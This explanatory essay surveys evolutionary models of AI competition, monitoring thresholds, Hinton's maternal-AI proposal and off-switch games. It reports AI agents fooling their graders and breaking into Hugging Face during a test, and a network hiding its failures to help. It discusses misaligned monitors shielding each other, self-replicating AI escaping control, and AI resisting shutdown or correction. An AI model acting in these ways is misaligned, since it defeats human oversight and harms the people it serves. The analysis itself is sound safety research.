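The assumption that AI will need people less is more plausible, because companies are trying to automate every kind of work, including building and maintaining computers. It could still be wrong, or the change could take much longer than the growth in capability suggests. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people as well as how capable it is. One way to do this would be to estimate how long data centres would keep running if people stopped working in power stations, mines and chip factories.

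## Whether mutual benefit survives competition among AI systems

An AI system that needs people may still do better by leaving its competitors to do the helping. Suppose one system spends a tenth of its resources on public health and another spends nothing. Both can draw on the healthier workforce, but the system that spent nothing has more left to make copies of itself. So even if people and AI as a whole benefit each other, the systems that help people may not be the ones that spread.

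### How partners in nature deal with cheats

Biologists face the same puzzle whenever two species help each other, because an individual that takes the benefit and gives nothing back should leave more offspring. On coral reefs, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer the larger fish's mucus and sometimes cheat by biting it off. A large fish with several cleaners in reach will leave one that bites it and visit another, which biologists call "partner choice". If it has only one cleaner nearby, it chases the cheat instead, which they call a "sanction".

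Plants use sanctions too. Soybeans feed bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In an experiment that Mohseni cites, Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003) replaced the air around some roots with nitrogen-free gas, so the bacteria had nothing to convert. Those bacteria reproduced only about half as much, probably because the plant cut their oxygen supply. A soybean can do this without goodwill or understanding, but only because it has leverage through its control of something the bacteria need.

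Some lasting partnerships are much more unequal. Mitochondria, which release energy inside nearly all animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, so the cell now controls the mitochondria. They have lasted for more than a billion years because cells need what they do. When that need ends, the partnership can end too. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, acquired bacterial genes that took over the last essential job of its mitochondria, and it now has none.

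The weaker partner can also survive because the stronger one breeds it. Biologists count domestication as a mutualism because they measure benefit by survival and reproduction. By that measure, cattle have done very well. There are about a billion of them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. But large numbers don't make life good for a cow slaughtered at five. Mohseni measures benefit by how well off people are, so he would not count a future with twenty billion miserable people as a mutualism, though biologists might.

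### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao ask when the dependence that Butler counted on would make helpful AI systems spread. Their answer relies on the fact that a bad update or a power cut can stop every copy of an AI system at once. People then choose which copies to repair.

1. A lineage is a family of AI systems that share a design, such as the same weights or training recipe. Each copy either helps people, which costs it a fraction c of the resources it could have spent on making more copies, or spends everything on copying itself.
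2. In each cycle of training and release, which lasts from three months to a year, there is a probability p that a failure hits every copy in the lineage.
3. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. The lineage may also be able to restore some copies without them.
4. Over many cycles, the lineage with the highest compound growth outnumbers the others.

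When growth compounds, one large loss can outweigh many small gains. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a self-directed copy turns into 2 copies in a normal cycle and a helpful one into 1.8. After a failure, people restore all the helpful copies and none of the self-directed ones. Over twenty cycles with one failure, a lineage whose copies all help grows about 71,000-fold. A lineage in which half the copies help loses the other half in the failure but still grows about 99,000-fold. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure, which wipes it out. Helping people therefore works like insurance, and this can affect which systems spread even if the systems don't understand it.

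If people do nothing except restore systems, the share of helpful copies that gives the fastest long-run growth is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

where h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The formula applies when s is above one half. If the result is negative, no copies help, and if it is above 1, they all do.

Suppose failures occur in one cycle in fifty and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources. If people never make a mistake and the lineage can't restore itself, 20 per cent of copies help. No copies help if people's accuracy is below about 86 per cent, even when the lineage depends on them completely. Helping also disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, even if people are perfectly accurate. Smaller changes in both also reduce helping, so with an accuracy of 95 per cent and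 a self-restoration ability of 10 per cent, fewer than 4 per cent of copies help.

A lineage could cross the limit on self-restoration by putting resources into its own backups. Lo and Zhao find that the fastest-growing lineages stop helping people altogether once backups save more copies than the same resources would if used to help people. A lineage could also cross the limit just by growing. If engineers can restore a million copies after a failure and the number of copies rises from one million to ten million, each copy can expect only a tenth as much help, so any ability it has to recover alone matters more.

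These examples leave out the rewards people give in ordinary times, mainly by paying for systems they find useful. If those rewards cover the cost of helping, every copy helps, even if failures never happen. If accuracy is 90 per cent and helping costs a tenth of a copy's normal output, a reward worth an eighth of that output is enough. This case seems closer to today's market, where AI companies earn money because customers want what their systems do. The insurance would matter most if AI systems could get the resources they need without pleasing people.

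### Who checks, and how much help is enough

People have to find out which AI systems are helpful before they can reward them. Suppose a hospital pays auditors to check whether its AI supplier's systems help patients. If suppliers everywhere improve as a result, hospitals that paid for no audits benefit just as much without the expense. Economists call this type of benefit a public good, and people tend to provide too little of it.

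In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check AI systems bear a burden that others avoid. If everyone shares the benefit equally, those who check have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. Checking can survive if those who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only when enough people already check, because a few can't change how AI systems behave.

A habit of auditing software seems unlikely to spread or die out through people's children. Governments can also tax everyone to pay for inspectors, as they do for food. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change their result. But the problem could return between countries, since a country that inspected AI strictly would pay for safety that its neighbours enjoyed for free.

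Even if some helpfulness survives, there may be too little of it to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that AI's influence increases as AI becomes more abundant. If both kinds of activity have equally strong effects and AI's influence has no limit, people need at least half of AI activity to be helpful. In the example with one failure in fifty cycles, insurance supports at most 20 per cent. If AI could also outgrow the human population without human help, people would eventually die out.

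An AI population that couldn't restore itself at all would be less dangerous. As people declined, they would do less repair work, so failures would shrink the AI population and the harm it did before people disappeared. When AI can restore itself to some extent, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran one simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only when the failures happened. In 52 per cent of the runs, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures could save people by slowing AI's growth while people became better able to repair it. Lo and Zhao warn against treating these illustrative numbers as forecasts.

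They also find that when people judge AI systems imperfectly, harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful or that escape human control.

### When sanctions are strong enough

Mohseni asks how strong sanctions have to be, using a model that leaves out failures and repairs. AI systems in the model spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned system leaves people a share x of the resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned system with probability q, and it then loses a fraction σ of its resources. The loss could come from a developer retiring some of its copies or from customers leaving. Misaligned systems spread if the expected penalty, σq, is less than x.

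Suppose aligned systems leave people a share of 0.2, the penalty for detected misalignment is 0.5 and the chance of detection is 0.8. A misaligned system then loses 0.4 on average and keeps 0.6, while an aligned one keeps 0.8, so the misaligned systems die out. If monitors caught fewer than 40 per cent of misaligned systems, those systems would spread.

The result is less stable if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors never catch other systems, so detection gets worse as misaligned systems become more common.

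| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What a misaligned system keeps | What an aligned system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Misaligned systems die out below a tipping point of 50 per cent and take over above it. Real misaligned systems might not protect one another so reliably. One whose only goal was to find prime numbers could gain by reporting a rival competing for the same chips. But copies of a single model might well protect each other, or share the blind spots that let a misaligned system go undetected. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

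Competition can weaken alignment even when every AI system cares about people to some extent. A system that wants people to do well gets what it wants even if another system helps them, so the systems that care least give least and grow fastest. Mohseni simulated a population in which 80 per cent of the systems were almost perfectly aligned, while AI became more capable and more independent. If the mix of systems stayed fixed, the average person became worse off than before AI once AI was about 180 times as capable as at the start. With fast selection among the systems, this happened at about seven times the starting capability. He assumed that detection would get worse as capability rose. When it didn't get worse, people stayed better off than before AI for longer.

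### Natural selection or breeding

In both models, AI systems spread according to the resources they gather or the copies they produce. At present, though, companies decide which systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes breeding a better comparison than natural selection. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had argued that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, they pass on their traits, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expected this to produce selfish systems that seek power.

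Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions. People bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. As long as people choose which systems to develop and release, they can select against selfishness.

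Boudry and Friederich point out that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because people also breed dogs to fight and armies may want AI that kills. They are more optimistic about commercial competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. That example is encouraging, but a plane crash is hard to hide. An AI that slowly made its users worse at judging evidence could keep its good reputation for years.

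An intelligent system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its real goals. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. They are right, but a system could still deceive its breeders if training produced selfish goals in some other way, a possibility they set aside.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes two of their objections to the comparison with domestication. One is that anybody can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so nobody controls its breeding as a whole. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval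 farmers made their own choices about breeding crops, with nobody in overall control, and the crops didn't turn wild. This is a good reply as long as a person makes each choice, even if some choose badly.

The other objection is that people breed cows for milk but AI for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that lets people control it. Boudry answers that chess engines have become far stronger than people without becoming harder to control, but they are superhuman only at chess. A version of his essay appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Two months later, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. According to Lo and Zhao, the roughly 1,200 agents in the test put much of their effort into working out how to fool the software that graded them. This exposes a weakness in the comparison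 with animal breeding, though it doesn't show that AI has begun to breed on its own. Breeding for gentleness works only if the breeder can tell which animals are gentle, and dogs can't alter the scores they are given.

All of these writers agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous. The danger might not be immediate. A commenter on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors. Lo and Zhao's simulations show a similar delay. In populations that were mostly helpful when human control ended, at least 87 per cent of AI activity was still helpful a human generation later, though in the long run the figure fell to between 20 and 48 per cent. The fall typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years if a cycle lasts six months. But if a system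 could copy and modify itself in a day, 600 cycles would take less than two years.

Removing such systems could also make the survivors harder to remove, as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. For this reason, Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control, according to a press release from HUN-REN, Hungary's research network. Boudry supports a ban on AI agents that replicate themselves in the wild, but expects some to get loose eventually. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, though he concedes that human hunters wiped out several species of large animal. He would rely on docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones. By Mohseni's calculation, that would work only while enough of the hunters were aligned.

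## An AI that cares for people as a parent does

An AI that no longer needed people, and that people couldn't hurt, would treat them well only if it cared about them. Geoffrey Hinton thinks researchers should try to build one that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. He proposed this in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, and was still arguing for it in the autumn of 2026.

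### Hinton's proposal

At Ai4, Hinton criticised technology companies for trying to keep AI submissive. 21st Century Tech's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology "Motherly Instincts"* quotes him as saying that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants. You can fire an assistant, he said, but "you can't fire your mother, thankfully".

Hinton explained the idea in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said the heads of the big companies imagine themselves as bosses with a very intelligent assistant, "probably female", who does everything while they take the credit. He thinks this is hopeless once the assistant is much more intelligent than the boss, and that people should instead see themselves as the babies and build a mother that cares more about them than about itself.

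According to a slide from his Toronto talk in spring 2026, quoted by BetaKit, such an AI would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He told an audience in Tenerife on 20 October to think of AI systems as mothers, not as "our ridiculous assistants", ABC Color reported.

His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

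1. People can't keep AI systems submissive once those systems are much more intelligent than they are.
2. The only known case of a much less intelligent being controlling a much more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
3. Developers could build a mother's kind of care into AI.
4. An AI that could rewrite itself would choose to keep that care.
5. Therefore, people should try to build AI that cares for them as a mother does.

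### Whether submission has to fail

Hinton supports the first premise by imagining someone who controls the AI's off switch. The AI can only talk to her. It explains that if she uses the switch, the electricity will fail and people will starve, so she doesn't use it.

This is a strong argument against relying on a person who listens to the AI, especially since AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters. The argument is weaker against relying on a switch held by several people who never talk to the AI. But somebody would have to tell them when to use the switch, and that person would depend on what the AI let her see.

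The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that wants to obey. In a reply quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, called Hinton's idea "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". He would hardwire AI so that it can only pursue objectives that people give it, within guardrails. He considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compares these guardrails to animal instincts.

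Hinton's general objection to plans for submissive AI is that much smarter systems will find "all sorts of ways to get around that". The objection is fair if the guardrails conflict with the AI's goals. But an AI whose goals include staying within the guardrails has no reason to get around them, and it isn't obvious that developers would find it easier to make an AI care about people than obey them.

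But LeCun's two main guardrails can conflict. If a man tells his AI to bet his savings on a horse, submission requires it to place the bet and empathy gives it a reason to refuse. A mother would try to stop the bet, but LeCun would have to decide which guardrail comes first for an AI.

### Whether a baby controls its mother

When a baby cries at night, its mother gets up, but she decides whether to feed it, change it or leave it to settle. She holds it still for a vaccination while it screams, and if it picks up a small battery, she takes the battery away. To control her, the baby would have to be able to get what it wants even when she disagrees. It can only move her to act, and she then uses her own judgement about what to do.

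Hinton's description in Tenerife was closer to this: he said that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does because her instinct drives her to attend to it. That is true, and the baby may need nothing more to survive. But the example shows only how people might do well without controlling a superintelligence, not how they could control one.

Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, rejected the image for a related reason the day after his talk at Ai4. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said, according to Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. She wants AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency", and said that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity. A baby has very little agency, so her objection is strongest if the baby doesn't control its mother. Hinton could answer that people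 will lose control anyway and had better lose it to something kind. People would still be losing something, even if he is right and the loss may be unavoidable.

Rulers have often had cleverer advisers, and rules can keep a less able person in charge when enough other people enforce them. In 1890 the German emperor Wilhelm II, aged 31, forced out his chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who was by most accounts a far abler politician. Wilhelm could do this because the constitution let him dismiss a chancellor, and the army and the civil service would have obeyed him. Hinton could reply that he means much less intelligent beings controlling much more intelligent ones, and that the gap between the two men was tiny by comparison. Rules would also be little help if AI systems did the enforcing, or if one AI could outwit everyone at once. Rulers can also lose power while keeping their title, as Japan's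 emperors did for most of the period from 1192 to 1868, when shoguns governed the country.

Cats are a closer parallel to babies. When some cats want food, they add a high note to their purr, similar in pitch to a baby's cry, and their owners get up and feed them. So the baby isn't quite the only example. But the owner also decides when the cat goes to the vet, so cats don't show that the less intelligent party can be in control either.

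### Where a parent's care comes from

A baby carries half of its mother's genes, so genes that make her look after it tend to survive in the baby. People carry no copies of an AI, so nothing similar would make an AI care about them.

People can care for those who aren't kin, as adoptive parents do. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) traces human morality to mammals' care for their offspring, which spread to mates, relatives and larger groups. This history makes it plausible that an AI could care about creatures very unlike itself. But evolution extended care that mammals already had, and developers would first have to create that care in an AI.

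Parental care also sometimes fails. Some parents neglect or injure their children, and hamsters sometimes eat their young. In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy. She notes that many women don't bond with their babies immediately, and that research finds the bond often has to be learned. This partly supports Hinton's proposal, because AI systems learn too. But it also suggests that mothers are reliable partly because relatives, neighbours and courts watch them. Hinton himself mentioned social pressure at Ai4, and he told Zhao that if one AI mother went rogue, only other AI mothers could control her.

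Marie Boran raises a different objection in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (2026). She calls the proposal "sexist", though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. She cites a description of the proposal as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". That phrase comes from Rogelberg's *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), not from Hinton, who was mocking a "classic male view of the world" when he described the boss and his assistant. His premises would still hold if he said "parent" instead, since fathers also care for their children. Boran also argues that people need governance and accountability more than a metaphor, and this point doesn't depend on whether he says "mother" or "parent".

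Boran also relays an objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring, and might stop when its incentives changed. But people's safety depends on how the AI reliably behaves, whatever produces the behaviour. Boran is right that good behaviour today doesn't guarantee it later, but the same is true of a human nanny, who has the biology that computers lack.

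### Raising a small network to care

Hinton told his audience at Ai4 that he wasn't sure how to build an AI that cares for people as a parent does. When asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really" (Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*). He is more hopeful about cooperation between countries. He told Zhao that making an AI not want to take over is more or less separate from making it smarter, so rival countries could share methods for preventing that desire without revealing how their best systems work.

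Balogh has built a very small version in a simulated world, where a few people sometimes ask for water and a neural network has two steps to bring it. The network also earns a reward for its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game. A second network, called the mother, blocks the first network's harmful actions while it is learning and is then removed.

The child network learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable it is for the people affected, including what help they can still get afterwards. Suppose somebody is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Carrying on with the game hurts nobody yet, but it should score 0.2 because it leaves too little time to help safely. Giving the poisoned water scores 0 and replacing it scores 1. A veto then restricts the network to actions that score at least 0.5, or to the best available if none does. When an action affects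 several people, the lowest of their scores counts.

In five runs, no network with the veto poisoned anyone, even after Balogh raised the reward for the game thirtyfold. One of the five kept causing other avoidable harm because it had learned to score actions only by their immediate effects. Networks trained to look ahead caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

In another trial, Balogh added an action that let the network hide a failure to help. A network that had learned from reports about people used this action on almost every step. The reported harm was zero, while the real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A network that tracked whether people got their water didn't hide failures when doing so would hurt someone. Reed warblers make a mistake like the first network's when they feed a cuckoo chick whose calls sound like a whole nest of their own young. An AI that responded only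 to signs of human happiness might care for whatever produced the signs.

These results are encouraging for a world with 27 kinds of situation and a list of harms that people wrote in advance. Nobody has a list like that for ordinary life. The networks had no way to remove the veto, and Balogh says he has no general result on whether a network would keep the veto if it could remove it, so his trials don't test Hinton's last premise. His design is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother, because the network's goal is still to play its game and the veto stops it.

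### Whether an AI would keep its care

An agent deciding whether to change its goals has to judge the change by the goals it has now. Suppose an exhausted mother could take a pill that would stop her minding her baby's crying. She would love to sleep, but she refuses the pill because she cares about the baby now and knows it would go hungry. Hinton used a similar example in Tenerife. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared about people would foresee what it might do to them if it stopped caring, and would not rewrite itself that way.

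This is a good reason to expect that an AI wouldn't deliberately stop caring, if it cared about people more than whatever it would gain by stopping. How much care that takes depends on what else it wants and how capable it is. The argument doesn't cover changes that nobody chooses. A mother can lose patience with her baby without deciding to, and further training could alter an AI's goals without it or its developers noticing. At Ai4, Hinton claimed only that "most of them" would want to keep the instinct.

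A more serious weakness is that the argument applies just as well to bad goals. If training had given an AI a slightly wrong goal, such as keeping people smiling, it would have the same reason to protect that goal and to stop people from correcting it. This makes it more important to get the care right the first time, and nobody knows how to do that.

Even genuine care might not preserve the baby's influence. Some parents stop answering every cry, and a few buy earplugs, because they think their baby will sleep better in the long run. An AI that cares about people has a reason to go on wanting what is good for them, but it could likewise conclude that they would be better off if it took less notice of their protests, and rewrite itself accordingly.

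Parents eventually have to listen to their children, because children grow up. A good parent lets a four-year-old choose her socks and a seventeen-year-old choose her friends, and expects to have no say later on. People would never catch up with a superintelligence the way a daughter catches up with her mother. Most people are also already adults, with settled views about how to live.

### A patient who refuses

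A woman of sixty has gangrene in her foot. An AI knows that she will die within a month if she keeps the foot and live another twenty years if a surgeon removes it. She understands this but refuses the operation because she would rather die than live without her foot.

| Model | Who decides | What happens | Who can remove the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a young child | The parent | The surgeon operates | A court, but not the child |
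| Court-appointed guardian | The guardian, but only if a court finds that she can't decide | No operation, because she can | The court |
| Doctor bound by consent | The patient | No operation | The patient can choose another doctor |

If she were six, her parents would agree to the operation and the surgeon would perform it while she was under anaesthetic. Few people would object. If her parents refused, a court would probably overrule them.

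A guardian has similar powers over an adult, but normally only after a court finds that the adult can't make the decision herself. Even then, the guardian should take account of what she wanted when she could still decide. In England, the court would ask whether she can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it and communicate her choice. An unwise choice isn't enough to show that she lacks these abilities, and it doesn't matter if somebody else could weigh the information better. If the standard rose with the most intelligent mind available, a superintelligence would make every adult incompetent and in need of a guardian.

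A doctor would explain the danger, look for other treatments and ask her again the next day, but he couldn't operate without her consent. In 1993 the High Court in London heard the case of a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who had refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. The surgeons put his chance of survival without the operation at about 15 per cent. The court found that he understood the choice and forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent, and he survived and kept his foot.

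That outcome shows that doctors can be wrong, but the AI in this example isn't. Suppose it also knows that a year after the operation she would be glad to be alive. This is the strongest case for paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Without the operation, she would lose twenty years that she would have enjoyed, because of a preference that would have faded. But if her future gratitude were enough to justify operating, it would also justify choosing her religion or her husband for her, and an AI that could always predict what she would later be glad of would leave her nothing to decide.

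Hinton's proposal, taken literally, would give AI a parent's authority over people. A mother doesn't need her baby's consent, and the baby can't fire her. Hinton could reply that a good mother would plead with a sixty-year-old daughter to accept treatment and drive her to the hospital, but wouldn't drug her if she refused. That is true of most mothers, but they hold back because they accept that the decision is their daughter's. Care alone wouldn't stop them, since many would give anything to save her. An AI would need that restraint as well as care, and developers would have to build it in separately, knowing that some people would die as a result.

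Even a rule requiring her consent might not protect her from an AI that was good enough at persuasion. At Ai4, Hinton warned that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets, which loving mothers also do. If the AI could find the one sentence that would make her sign the form, she would have consented, but the AI would have made the decision. The rule would have to limit how the AI may persuade her. For example, the rule could allow the AI to let her talk to people who have lost a foot, but forbid it to search her messages for the fear most likely to change her mind.

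## AI as servant, partner or part of the human mind

A loving AI that overruled the patient to save her life would take away her say in it. Other proposals try to leave people with more control by having AI serve them, work alongside them or become part of their minds. These relationships differ in who sets the goals, who can end the arrangement and what people and AI each contribute.

| Relationship | Who sets the goals | Who can end it | What people contribute |
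|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | People | People | The goals, and a decision to stop if something goes wrong |
| Partner | People, or people and AI together | Either side | Something the AI lacks or does worse |
| Merger | A person whose mind is partly artificial | The person, until she can't think without the artificial part | The original brain |

### A servant whose goals people set

The Decoder reports that LeCun expects AI systems to become more intelligent than people in every domain, but thinks humans will remain the "apex species". He told the journalist Billy Perrigo in 2024 that AI will be "subservient to us" because people set its goals. He thinks the urge to dominate comes from evolving in hierarchical groups, not from intelligence. He said orangutans don't live in such groups and have no such urge.

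Perrigo replied that this is why humans are the dominant species and orangutans aren't. That doesn't weaken LeCun's case, since he wants AI to resemble the orangutan. But AI, unlike an orangutan, has tasks to carry out for people. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

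The main objection to LeCun's prediction that AI will be subservient is that people set an AI's goals only indirectly. Developers choose the training, but the system may end up pursuing something else. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI told them to. LeCun's guardrails are meant to prevent such behavior, so his prediction depends on whether they work.

A perfectly obedient AI would also have to obey somebody in particular. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, people's relationship is with whoever controls it. An obedient AI could help an employer cut wages, and the workers would gain nothing from its obedience.

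### A servant that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about its goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists his principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it doesn't know at first what those preferences are, and it learns about them from how people behave.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. That gives a 60 per cent chance that she would like it, with an average value of 30, and a 40 per cent chance that she wouldn't, with an average value of −20.

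1. If Rob books without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20), or 10.
2. If Rob does nothing, the value is 0.
3. If Rob proposes the booking and Alice can switch it off, she lets it go ahead only when she would like the hotel. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0, or 18.

The extra 8 is the average harm that Alice prevents. Rob's goal is whatever is best for her, and if she uses the switch, Rob avoids a mistake, so by its own calculation it should leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this holds whatever the exact numbers, as long as Rob's estimates allow for the action turning out either good or bad and Alice always chooses what is better for her.

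Rob has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking outright has an expected value of 40 and asking has 40.5. But Alice might sometimes give the wrong answer, perhaps because she is lying to herself about what she wants. Neth calculates that Rob should book without asking if she does this more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. With Rob's original beliefs, the limit is about 31 per cent.

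The main objection to Russell's machine is that it defers most when it knows least about people, and a superintelligence would probably learn a great deal about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that a machine shouldn't always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer her an off switch, because its task is clear and she can't judge its driving. A superintelligence could put every adult in the toddler's position.

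Even a perfectly rational person may not get the final say if the AI knows things she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old operating system or the new one, and only the AI knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

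| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks and she can't see which code it has, her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75, so the AI serves her better by sometimes acting without asking.

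The AI could tell her which code it has, and she could then make every decision herself. That works for one fact about some code, but it wouldn't work if the AI's reasons took her two hundred years to read. Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything she knows never needs to ask. In their model this does her no harm, because the AI shares her goals. But an AI with slightly wrong goals might stop asking for the same reason, and the off switch was supposed to protect her from that.

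### A servant with limited abilities

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft would limit what an AI servant can do. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes AI that always serves people and tends to specialise in particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or finding cleaner sources of energy. He contrasts it with an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

Such a system would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. It would be easier to control, like the club player's chess engine, because its owner would be better at everything outside its specialty.

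Keeping the AI limited would be difficult. A hospital that has a superhuman diagnostic AI will want it to order tests, then schedule surgeries, then negotiate with suppliers. Each addition is useful, and a competing developer may offer all of them at once. Suleyman's proposal could work if every leading developer accepted similar limits, but one company's restraint wouldn't stop another from building a system without them.

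### Licklider's partnership

The idea of a partnership with computers predates all of these proposals. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared it to the relationship between the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larvae feed inside the fig, and neither species can reproduce without the other. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, hoped people and computers would become as closely linked.

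He had recorded how he spent his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He admitted that one man's record was weak evidence, but it suggested a way to divide the work. Computers would calculate, plot graphs and test models, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

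Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", and was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He reckoned this left about 15 years to use the partnership, but added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". He thought those years would be the most creative in history.

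He also had a test for when a partnership was over. In some large military systems, the operators mainly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems semi-automatic rather than symbiotic, because the people in them were there "more to help than to be helped". By the same test, an office worker who spends her day approving an AI's expense claims because the law requires a human signature would not be the AI's partner.

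### Values that both sides shape

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Yi Zeng and colleagues consider AI with its own values, unlike Licklider's computers. They argue that a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep conventional human values and would ask for rights, including privacy and continued existence. They conclude that people and AI should align with each other. AI would learn empathy while people can still control it, people would make the final decisions when overseeing it, and human values would change too.

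Changing human values isn't bad in itself. If Europeans had made their values permanent in 1700, they would have kept accepting slavery. But when people and an AI adjust to each other's values, the result depends on which side gives way more easily. Suppose people's values start at 0 on some scale and the AI's at 100. Each year people move a tenth of the way towards the AI, and the AI moves a hundredth of the way towards them. They end up agreeing at about 91. This might be moral progress if the AI had better arguments and wasn't just more persuasive, but people would find it hard to tell which was the case.

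The proposal also leaves unresolved who decides. If people keep the final say whatever the AI wants, the AI is still a servant. If they don't, they rely for protection on the AI having accepted the shared values. Zeng and colleagues concede that harmony is not guaranteed, and say that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, April 2026) relies more on institutions. Its framework requires that both sides benefit, that people can reverse what an AI does, and that anyone it affects can contest its decisions. An AI could run a warehouse but couldn't redefine the company's aims. Someone whose job application an AI rejected could ask what data it had used and have the decision corrected.

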